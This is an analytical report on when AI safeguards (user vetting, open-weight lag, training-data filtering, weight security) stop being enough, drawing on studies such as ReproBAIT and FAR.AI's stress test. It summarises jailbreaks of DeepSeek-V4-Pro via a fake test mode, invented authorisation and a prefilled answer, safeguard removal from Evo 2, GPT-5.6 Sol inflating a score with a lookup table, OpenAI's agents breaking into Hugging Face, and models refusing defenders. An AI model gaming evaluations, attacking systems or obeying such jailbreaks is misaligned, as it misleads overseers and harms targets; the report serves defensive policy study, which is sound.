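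As OpenAI's models have become more capable, the same approval has given users less access to the newest ones. In June, OpenAI offered fewer refusals on GPT-5.5, then its default model, to applicants approved for its middle level, Blue. Blue approval still reduces refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. On GPT-6 Astra, however, Blue users get fewer refusals only if they are working within an organisation approved for Red. On GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, the request itself must use Red access to get fewer refusals. GPT-6 Cyber, the most specialised model, requires another approval in addition to Red.

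OpenAI seems to consider Blue vetting adequate up to about the level of GPT-6 Sol, but inadequate for GPT-6 Astra. This comes close to setting a capability level above which the vetting is no longer enough, though OpenAI lists models rather than giving a measured level.

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that the small group with early access to Astra's full cyber abilities would include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI planned to widen access through Blue once it was confident in the model's calibration. By late November, Blue approval alone still did not reduce Astra's refusals.

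Tight controls also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to fight the attack, but the models refused. According to Forlini, Hugging Face turned to an open Chinese model instead. A company under attack needs help within hours, but Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks and is currently taking longer because of high demand.

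### How vetting could fail

There is little public evidence on how often vetting fails. A headline in VKTR, an AI news site, referred to a report that an unauthorised group had gained access to Anthropic's most dangerous AI within days of its launch. If the report is right, even limiting access to a few dozen organisations did not keep unauthorised users out, but the headline does not show whether the cause was a stolen account, a dishonest user or a technical mistake. The terms of the two programmes include no figures on rejected applicants, hijacked accounts or expulsions, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate.

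The companies' rules at least show which failures they expect. Anthropic requires applicants to replace API keys, the codes that let software use a model, at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. From 15 December it will ban long-lived keys in every tier and require login methods that resist phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving away passwords. If an organisation exceeds its limit on Red Team users, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

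The more accounts a developer approves, the more likely it is that at least one will be hijacked. Suppose, for illustration, that each approved account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hijacked in a year, independently of the others. With 400 accounts, the chance of at least one hijacking that year is about 33%. With 10,000 accounts, at least one is almost certain, with about ten expected per year. If better hacking tools raise the chance per account to 1 in 100, even 400 accounts carry a 98% chance of at least one hijacking.

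As a list of vetted users grows, it stops being adequate at a lower level of capability, where the relevant capability is that of the attackers' tools. Stronger logins raise that level for account hijacking, but they do not stop an approved employee from misusing the model or lending a colleague the account. Background checks and monitoring have to deal with those risks.

### Tiered access to biological tools

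Biologists increasingly use AI tools trained on biological data, for example to design proteins. Many of these tools pose little risk, but some could help an attacker make a pathogen more dangerous. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes basing access on a tool's risk and on how much of the tool the user gets.

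| Risk of misuse | Example | Who may download the full tool | Who may use it through a hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | General protein or genome model, not validated in a laboratory | Identified users with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| Medium | Redesigns a virus used in gene therapy to evade immunity | Identified users who also have a reason to use the tool | Identified users with a relevant affiliation |
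| High | Trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Identified users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identified users with a reason to use the tool |

The checks become more demanding with each step. An institutional email address might be enough to show an affiliation. To accept that someone has a reason to use a tool, the developer might hold a video call, check a government ID and look for publications. For a specific project, it might ask for funding documents and contact a colleague.

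Carter and Butchello prefer hosted services for riskier tools because the host can monitor use and keep guardrails in place. Once a developer has published a tool in full, some version will probably always be available, and anyone with the skill can remove the guardrails. Hosting also helps scientists who lack the computers or technical expertise to run the tool themselves.

One objection is that the checks favour people at rich, established institutions. Several of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted flexible criteria for newer and poorer organisations, particularly in the Global South. One wanted a person, rather than an automated check, to judge applications. But judging each application carefully is expensive, and many university laboratories would struggle to keep it up.

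The framework also depends on which parts of a tool are hard to replace. Carter and Butchello note that a technically competent user who has the code, the training data and enough computing power can train a model that performs equally well. A coding agent could supply the competence and write the code, and withholding the code would then no longer protect the tool.

### ReproBAIT and the rebuilding of withheld tools

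In July 2026, Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warned that agents might increasingly approximate restricted tools from published papers and public data. In October, AISI and SecureBio published a test of how well they can do so. Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, asked coding agents to rebuild functions of three tools:

- **A closed-source molecular design tool**, which the researchers left unnamed for commercial reasons. Agents had to build a model that generates drug-like molecules. The score was the share of its outputs that were chemically valid.
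- **ProteinMPNN**, released in 2022, which proposes a sequence of amino acids for a given protein shape. The score was the share of amino acids that matched the natural protein.
- **RFdiffusion3**, released in 2025, which generates protein structures. Agents had to reproduce only its ability to generate a basic protein backbone without further requirements. The score was the share of backbones that passed a computer check of whether a protein could fold into that shape.

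A panel of language models rated the tools' complexity at 26, 43 and 73 out of 100, in that order. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein structure, was rated 100.

The agents had no internet access. They received the training data and either the abstract of the tool's paper or the full paper with its supplements. Each attempt could take up to 12 hours on one graphics processor. Four models made three attempts at each tool under each condition, for 72 attempts in total. Two of the models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T, are open-weight. The team also tried Claude Fable 5, but it refused the task.

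The table shows each model's best attempt as a percentage of the original tool's score. The first number is for agents that had only the abstract, and the second for those that had the full paper.

| Model | Molecular design tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 102 / 101 | 103 / 113 | 58 / 60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 102 / 100 | 85 / 94 | Did not build the tool |
| Kimi K3 | 101 / 100 | 89 / 98 | 0 / 0 |
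| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 101 / 100 | 79 / 82 | 6 / 55 |

The copies that scored above 100% were not better tools overall. Muthupandiyan and colleagues think the agents optimised harder for the one measure they knew about.

No agent clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored up to 105% by returning known protein structures from a lookup table, so the researchers did not count its attempts. In Claude Opus 5's two best attempts, at least 99 of the 100 backbones contained no beta sheets, one of the two main structural elements of proteins, whereas 98 of the original tool's 100 backbones did contain them. Opus was also unreliable, scoring 7%, 60% and 1% in its three attempts with the full paper.

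The 12-hour limit may explain some of these failures. The researchers ran RFdiffusion3's official training code for 12 hours on the same hardware, and it scored 0%. They hadn't adapted the code to the short time, so the result doesn't show whether a good copy is possible within the limit.

The full paper helped less than one might expect. It raised the average score across all models for ProteinMPNN from 84.5% to 92.2%. It made no useful difference for the molecular design tool because scores were already near the maximum, and the results for RFdiffusion3 varied too much to tell whether it helped.

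Some agents may have remembered parts of ProteinMPNN from their training. An automated judge found possible or clear signs of recall in 17 of 24 attempts at that tool, compared with 3 of 24 for the molecular design tool and 4 of 24 for RFdiffusion3. The ProteinMPNN results may therefore overstate how well agents could rebuild a tool they had never seen. The molecular design tool is a better test of this because its code was never public, but producing valid molecules is the easiest of the three tasks.

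An attempt cost an average of $13 for the molecular design tool, $19 for ProteinMPNN and $31 for RFdiffusion3. By comparison, Muthupandiyan and colleagues note that retraining AlphaFold 2 from scratch took dozens of academics. They conclude that withholding a tool's code does not by itself ensure control over its capabilities, because agents with the training data can rebuild selected functions from public descriptions. They say it is unclear how developers should respond, but see their results as a reason to explore controls on data.

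### What score would mark expiry?

ReproBAIT comes closest of any published test to directly measuring the capability level at which access controls stop being enough. Muthupandiyan and colleagues did not set a score at which withholding a tool stops working, but they suggest that future versions could set a threshold for each tool in advance.

One reasonable threshold is for the agent's copy to reach 100% of the original's score on every function that makes the tool dangerous, in the best of several attempts. The best attempt matters more than the average because an attacker can discard the failures. A more cautious developer might choose 90%, since a slightly worse copy could still be useful. The agent should receive only what an outsider could obtain.

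All four models reached 100% in at least one attempt on the molecular design task, but only Claude Opus 5 did on ProteinMPNN. If the pass mark were 90%, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 would also pass with the full paper, but only Opus would pass with the abstract alone. Publishing less would therefore have somewhat raised the capability level at which access controls stop being enough, but not enough to stop the best model tested.

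Another way to judge the value of withholding code is to compare an agent that lacks the code with someone who has it. ProteinMPNN's official training code reached 89% of the published performance in 12 hours on the same hardware. When given the full paper, three of the four models beat that result in their best attempts. Keeping the code secret would have achieved very little against these agents.

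For RFdiffusion3, the best genuine attempt reached 60%, and even that overstates its success because its outputs lacked beta sheets. Withholding such a tool's code might still work against the agents tested, at least if they have only 12 hours and one processor. But Anthropic and OpenAI now offer more capable models, and an attacker could spend much more than $31.

These results apply to selected functions of three tools, so they do not establish that an agent could fully copy any of the tools. The experiments also did not test how well withholding data works, because every agent received the training data. If a tool depends on unpublished laboratory measurements, withholding them could remain effective long after agents can write all the code.

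### Modifying tools and building new ones

An attacker may also be able to alter a tool that is already public. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (GovAI, April 2026), Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that agents could help people use biological tools, build new ones and remove their safeguards. They tested the removal of safeguards on Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genetic sequences. Its developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms out of the training data so that the model would be poor at working with them.

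Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used the coding agent Claude Code to retrain Evo 2 on some of the missing data. The work took a weekend and cost about $760, and the agent never refused or asked what the work was for. The retrained model was much better at predicting the virus sequences it had been trained on. It also seemed better at predicting similar sequences that were not in its training data, but that improvement could have been due to chance (p = 0.10).

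Black had earlier needed several weeks for similar work, but Lukosiute could use training code that other researchers had published in the meantime. Her engineering experience also makes her a poor stand-in for a complete novice. Righetti and colleagues think the retrained model poses little risk because better public models already exist, but they worry that developers might protect a more dangerous model in the same way. AISI similarly found that leaving data out of training worked as a safeguard for open-weight protein models but might not survive retraining.

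Building a harmful tool from scratch may be harder because of the data it needs. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million in 2021 and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The public database of protein structures it was trained on cost about $12 billion and took decades to assemble. If harmful tools need new data on that scale, better coding agents will not help an attacker much. But some narrow tasks may need far less data, and agents could gather data now scattered across paper appendices.

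Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that agents could choose existing biological tools and begin to use them, which could reduce the expertise an attacker needs. Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* that barriers built into these tools did not stop current AI agents.

Righetti and colleagues want developers of powerful biological tools to verify their users, and want developers of coding agents to test whether their models can modify or build such tools. They also recommend safeguards that do not depend on coding being difficult, such as restricting access to new data on dangerous pathogens and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

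### Slowing attackers and keeping records

Defenders of access controls can reply that the controls are useful even if a determined attacker could get around them. Most people who might misuse a model will not forge documents, steal an account or spend a weekend retraining a biological tool. People who apply for access give their names, and their requests leave a record. Anthropic keeps traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days by default, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought even simple monitoring, such as counting a user's queries, could expose unusual behaviour.

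This argument works well for hosted tools and models, where the developer can act on what it sees. It is weaker for withheld tools, because someone who rebuilds one never contacts its developer. If the attacker uses a commercial coding agent, the agent's developer may have a record, but it would have to recognise ordinary-looking programming as dangerous. In the Evo 2 experiment, Claude Code did not object. If the attacker runs an open-weight agent privately, no company has a record. The open-weight Kimi K3's rebuild of ProteinMPNN came within 3% of the original's score.

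Records also help only if someone reads them in time. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face a week after it happened, according to Forlini, and has since added more monitoring. A week's delay may be acceptable if an attacker needs months of laboratory work, but a cyberattack could be over by then.

Whether an access control is still enough depends on whether it is meant to deny attackers a capability or to delay and identify them. Someone with a good coding agent can rebuild a simple biological tool if its training data are public, so withholding the code no longer denies them the capability. Vetting users of a hosted version can still delay and identify attackers, as long as that version is enough of an improvement on a homemade copy that they apply for access.

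## When do freely downloadable models make a safeguard pointless?

A filter that catches every dangerous request can still prevent very little harm if an open-weight model can answer the same requests, because people whose requests are blocked can download that model instead. The filter becomes redundant once an open-weight model catches up with the model it protects, but jailbreak tests won't show this because the filter is as hard to bypass as before.

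A developer can repair a filter that fails to block harmful questions, but if freely downloadable models already answer those questions well, making the filter stricter only turns away more legitimate users. A filter can also become redundant for some capabilities before others. A new model's filter may block some questions that downloadable models already answer well and others that only the new model can answer. The developer could stop blocking the first kind at little risk and keep the filter for the rest.

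Two companies that each justify weak safeguards by pointing to the other's model could both withdraw their models, but nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have downloaded.

### Why dangerous capabilities get cheaper

Training a model to any fixed level of capability costs less each year because algorithms and chips improve, even though training the most capable model costs more. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives the example of GPT-3, which cost OpenAI an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. If costs kept falling at that rate, a capability that cost $100 million to create would cost $1 million four years later.

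Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a government can keep track of the few developers at the frontier, since they need enormous computing clusters. But helping a novice attack a power grid takes a fixed level of capability, and the number of people who can reach that level keeps growing. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Eventually inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

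An attacker doesn't have to pay for training if one developer publishes a suitable model. Running it is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI's collection of findings *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

A capability found only in guarded models will therefore probably appear in freely downloadable ones too. The timing depends on when someone chooses to publish an equivalent model, which falling costs make more likely but do not guarantee.

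### How far behind are open-weight models?

Testers measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by finding the first closed model that scored at least as high and counting the months between the two releases. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a general capability index on which GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, scored 51. That matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long open models will take to reach that score.

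AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, estimates that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The 7-month figure comes from "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older.

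AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also did not tune its set-up to get the most out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. On the other hand, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large jumps in cyber ability in April, and the estimate cannot show how soon open models will match them.

Testing of the next strong open model, Kimi K3, partly settled the question. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model in July, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint evaluation by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In one of the tests, ExploitBench, models try to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks.

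| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |

The Decoder reports that on ExploitBench, the leading closed models gained the ability to run their own code on the target for about 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none. Even so, Kimi K3 completed the entire attack on the network in one of its ten attempts, which AISI had first seen a closed model do in April. The best closed models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. One success is enough for an attacker who can tolerate nine failures. Measured by first success, Kimi K3 was about three months behind the closed models, although its average results were far below the frontier.

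In October, Epoch AI estimated the lag in cyber capability at 6 to 7 months, based on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. The lag may have stopped shrinking, but the two estimates aren't enough to tell, because Epoch AI and AISI use different tests. Estimates of the lag in overall capability differ too. Epoch AI found an average of four months since January 2026, whereas CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

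### Why biology may be different

AISI warns against applying its cyber estimate to other fields. In biology, the lag probably depends on whether an attacker needs general knowledge, a specialised tool or laboratory results.

The lag between restricted and freely downloadable models may be very short for general knowledge. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. On ExploitBench, however, Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2. The science questions are now too easy to separate the best models, so they could hide real differences in laboratory judgement. Even so, a filter that only blocks textbook biology is probably redundant already.

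The lag varies more for specialised tools. Developers typically publish the weights of protein models from the start, which leaves no lag. When Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 under tighter terms, an open competitor called Boltz-1 followed six months later, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Coding agents can now rebuild some simpler tools as well. But NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) expects gaps in data to widen the divide between open and proprietary tools. A company that runs its own experiments can keep the results private, and even a rival with better algorithms would have to repeat the laboratory work.

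NTI also considers it a significant constraint that AI can compute things that people can't yet carry out in a laboratory. A freely downloadable model may therefore match a safeguarded one on every test some time before it gives novices much practical help.

### How well are open models guarded?

Some open models refuse harmful requests, so a filter on a closed model would still serve a purpose if users could not get around those refusals. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested this for FAR.AI on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model. The model refused all their direct requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

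They then tried three simple attacks. The first was a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, which falsely describes the model as being in an unrestricted test mode. It took about 15 minutes and succeeded every time. The second, inventing a user with special authorisation, took 45 minutes. The third, writing the start of the model's answer so that it seemed to have already judged the request safe, took 150 minutes. The second and third attacks each succeeded 99.6% of the time overall, with rates between 98% and 100% across kinds of harm. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

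Some open models are harder to break. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even with the best of 30 public jailbreaks, and that jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop working attacks step by step without stating a malicious purpose. In SecureBio's tests, even the most cautious open model refused fewer than half of the dangerous biology questions.

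These tests covered only prompts, but anyone with the weights can also train the model to stop refusing. A developer who later finds a weakness cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. An open model's refusals, if they are good, may still stop casual misuse, but a closed model's developer shouldn't count on them to stop a determined attacker.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its becoming cheap and widely available. She proposed the idea in reply to a plan for keeping dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely. She thinks permanent restriction would fail, but that a delay can give society time to prepare for attacks it knows are coming.

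For cyberattacks, Toner suggests helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, building the best AI into widely used defensive software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment, and improving outbreak detection. She offers these as rough ideas, since she isn't an expert in either field.

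Suppose a dangerous capability appears in a guarded model in January and open models lag by 6 months, so a freely downloadable model has it in July. If a defence takes 9 months to build and work starts in January, it is ready in October, and society is exposed for 3 months. The length of exposure is the time needed to build the defence, minus the lag and any head start, or zero if the result is negative.

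| Case | Free access from | Defence ready | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | July | October | 3 |
| Lag of 4 months | May | October | 5 |
| Lag of 10 months | November | October | 0 |
| Work starts 3 months early | July | July | 0 |
| No safeguard on the first model | January | October | 9 |
| Nobody builds the defence | July | Never | No limit |

The safeguard cuts the exposure from 9 months to 3, so it is worth having even though it fails before the defence is ready. If nobody builds the defence, the same safeguard only postpones the danger from January to July. The example assumes that the safeguard works perfectly until July, which a real one would not.

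Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can wait before publishing the weights of very capable models, and researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, which gives defenders the head start described in the fourth row. She thought the buffer for helping novices make known pathogens had already begun when OpenAI reported that its Deep Research system was on the cusp of being able to help them.

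### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer who wants to publish a model's weights can try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. If this succeeds, an attacker has no hidden knowledge to uncover and has to teach the model that material.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. They listed terms associated with biological threats and removed every document containing at least two of them, about 8% of the initial training data. In another version, they used a classifier to check some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. The filtered models did much worse on questions related to biological weapons but no worse on unrelated subjects.

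O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on chosen material. The filtered models still resisted this after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Attackers could usually undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps.

When the prompt included a passage with the dangerous information needed to answer, the filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such a passage gains little from the model. That is true when the passage answers the question outright, but a capable agent might find and combine material that a novice could not. Filtering may therefore protect less as models get better at research.

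*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a run of ten thousand steps costs about $50 in computing, if the attacker already has suitable text.

### What filtering did to protein models

Maiwald and colleagues, from AISI, Oxford and other institutions, studied models that learn from protein sequences. The earlier experiments on Evo 2 could not show how much of the performance lost to filtering they had restored, because nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

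The new study trained filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model, ESM-2, in sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the training data. The widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the data. The researchers then tested whether the models could fill in hidden parts of a protein sequence, predict the effects of mutations, and predict which distant parts of a protein touch.

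Filtering made the models worse at all three tasks for viral proteins, and the damage grew with model size. The effect was clearest in mutation prediction, which the researchers scored by how well a model's ranking of mutations correlated with laboratory results. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071, or 36% as much, with all viral proteins removed. On other proteins, the filtered models kept 99% of the improvement.

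The losses varied widely between virus families. At the largest size, the mutation score fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. A developer who looked only at the average fall of 0.124 might think the filter protected against misuse involving influenza, when it had barely changed what the model could do with that family.

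Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the excluded viral proteins. The table shows the computing cost of matching the unfiltered model, using their price of $4 an hour for a high-end processor. All the dollar figures except the range at the bottom right are conversions at that rate.

| Model size | Predicting mutation effects | Filling in hidden sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters | Under $1 | $1 to $1.50 |
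| 650 million | $2 to $4 | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | $16 to $24 | $47 to $79 |

The fine-tuned models recovered on average, though not perfectly on every test, and got slightly worse at non-viral proteins. An attacker might regain part of the ability without the viral data. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its original gap in predicting viral mutations. An unfiltered model given the same training stayed well ahead.

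Larger models cost more to restore, and Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger ones, though it is hard to say at what size. For filling in sequences, the cost rose roughly tenfold or more between the 150-million- and 650-million-parameter models, but only three- to sixfold between the 650-million and 3-billion ones. The researchers studied one type of model, with one training run for each version, and did not look for cheaper attacks. They also measured skill with viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm.

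Filtering alone is therefore adequate only against people who cannot get the missing data or cannot do the fine-tuning. For proteins, most of the data are public, and coding agents can increasingly do the fine-tuning. Righetti and colleagues likewise conclude that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them.

More encouragingly, filtering only some viral families out of the training data mostly made the models worse at those families and not at others. The models seem to need examples from a family to become good at it. If laboratories restricted access to new data on a dangerous family, an attacker could not easily substitute sequences from its harmless relatives.

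### Is the delay worth its cost?

The best argument for delay is that developers can't take weights back once they publish them, but can still publish after waiting. In the example above, a three-month wait would have removed the exposure entirely. Defenders can meanwhile use the guarded models to find and fix weaknesses. Much of the delay also requires nothing from governments, since many leading developers keep their best models closed anyway. Toner supports this kind of delay.

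The burden grows if governments try to extend the delay indefinitely. Rules for any fixed level of capability would eventually apply to private individuals, which *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* calls both impractical and undesirable. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute says nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was somewhat enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium. Restrictions also deprive legitimate users of the benefits of open models. According to AISI, organisations can run these models privately, adapt them, and rely on them without fear that the provider will change or withdraw them.

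Defences in society don't depend on which model an attacker used. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* divides them into avoiding harmful use, defending against it, and remedying the damage. If criminals use AI to write deceptive emails, a company can make its staff's contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise the emails, and plant false documents so that stolen files are less useful. These measures still help after an open model catches up. But such defences can also become inadequate. Training staff to spot deceptive emails, for example, will stop working if AI learns to write emails that nobody can tell from real ones.

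Some defences also take far longer to build than any likely lag. If a new vaccine platform takes five years, a six-month lag covers a tenth of that time, so most of the protection has to come from starting early. Toner concedes that buffers may be too short if AI advances very quickly, or if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes published models much better at hacking.

Delay helps most where defenders can finish their work within months, as they often can in software. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, across six releases. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. Browser makers could shorten that gap without waiting for anyone to restrict a model.

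## When does the security of model weights stop being enough?

Securing a model's weights is enough as long as nobody who would try to steal them can succeed. More capable AI makes this harder to ensure because it attracts stronger attackers and gives weaker ones hacking tools for attacks that only strong attackers could carry out before. A developer can't recall a stolen model, so it has to improve security before attackers become strong enough to succeed.

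### What a thief gets

A thief who has the weights can run the model without filters or account checks and train it to stop refusing requests. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that the thief could then redistribute an unrestricted version at scale.

According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), building a model takes data, better algorithms and a great deal of computing, whereas someone who steals an equivalent model needs only enough computing to run it and knowledge of its architecture, which may be possible to work out from the weights. The computing used to build GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. RAND put the cost of running a stolen model at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

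Developers can do nothing about a stolen copy of a model's weights, though they can usually repair other failures, for example by closing a hijacked account. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. It cites reports about Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

The harm from stolen weights depends on what the thief does with them. If a criminal group publishes the weights, every safeguard on the original model becomes pointless. If a foreign intelligence service keeps them secret, the developer's filters still stop novices, and the danger comes from what that state does with the model.

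Each model's weights need protection only while the model is more capable than those anyone can download. But a leading developer nearly always has a newer model worth stealing, so it can never let its security lapse.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories ranging from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. It sorted attacks into five classes by the resources behind them and defined a security level for each class.

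| Level | What it should withstand | Typical attackers | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and hackers who attack at random | Standard commercial security products |
| 2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Skilled individuals, and capable groups making little effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that makes weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
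| 4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The same states, on the few targets they care about most | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The first two levels consist largely of applying ordinary security measures thoroughly. Level 2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. From level 3 up, the defender has to assume that attackers already have some access or know about flaws the defender doesn't.

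These levels are expert estimates, and the experts disagreed most about the top ones. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. RAND says only that a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to withstand most such operations.

### How long level 5 would take

In 2024, RAND concluded that level 5 was not yet achievable. It expected some of the work to take years and thought companies would probably need help from the national security community.

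Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of the requirements for SL5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. They plan for an attack comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with up to $1 billion and expertise well ahead of what is publicly known.

The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The six-month target depends on a company having already built secure buildings, bought special hardware and set up a system for vetting staff. Chip makers need years to add security features, and a company can influence a chip only if it approaches the maker before the design stage ends.

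The draft requires a network with no outside connection. Machines that hold the weights would sit in "enclaves", each inside a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Suppose a model takes up 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabyte a second (both figures are invented). Any thief who couldn't disable the limit would need 23 days to copy the model out. RAND's experts argued fiercely about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

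An isolated network suits a model that only the company's own staff use, not one that serves millions of customers. RAND thought that protecting the latter at level 5 would take more research. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to fully automating AI research, which would gain more from using its best model in its own laboratory than from selling it as a product. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, according to the draft. If OpenAI is right and the task force meets its target, level 5 will be available at about the time companies first need it, or up to a year or so later.

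Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough, whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a state, and whether defenders can reliably detect attacks hidden in training data.

### More capable models attract stronger attackers

RAND classifies operations rather than the organisations that run them. The same intelligence agency may attack one company routinely, which is class 4, and make another company one of its few top priorities, which is class 5. An AI company can therefore face a stronger attack because its model has become more important to a government, even if the government's hackers have not improved.

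The cost of an attack is a poor guide to whether a state will attempt it. RAND points out that states develop tools once and use them in many operations, so an attack that would cost a newcomer $500,000 to prepare may cost a state very little. More interest also means more attempts, which raises the chance that one succeeds.

Rivals are already trying to obtain American models' capabilities without stealing the weights. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports a warning from the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the American cyber defence agency) that China-based AI companies are using distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A company can therefore protect its weights perfectly and still lose some of their value. A later RAND report makes a similar point about the techniques behind AI progress, which are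 spread across code, documents and employees' memories, while weights can be kept in one place.

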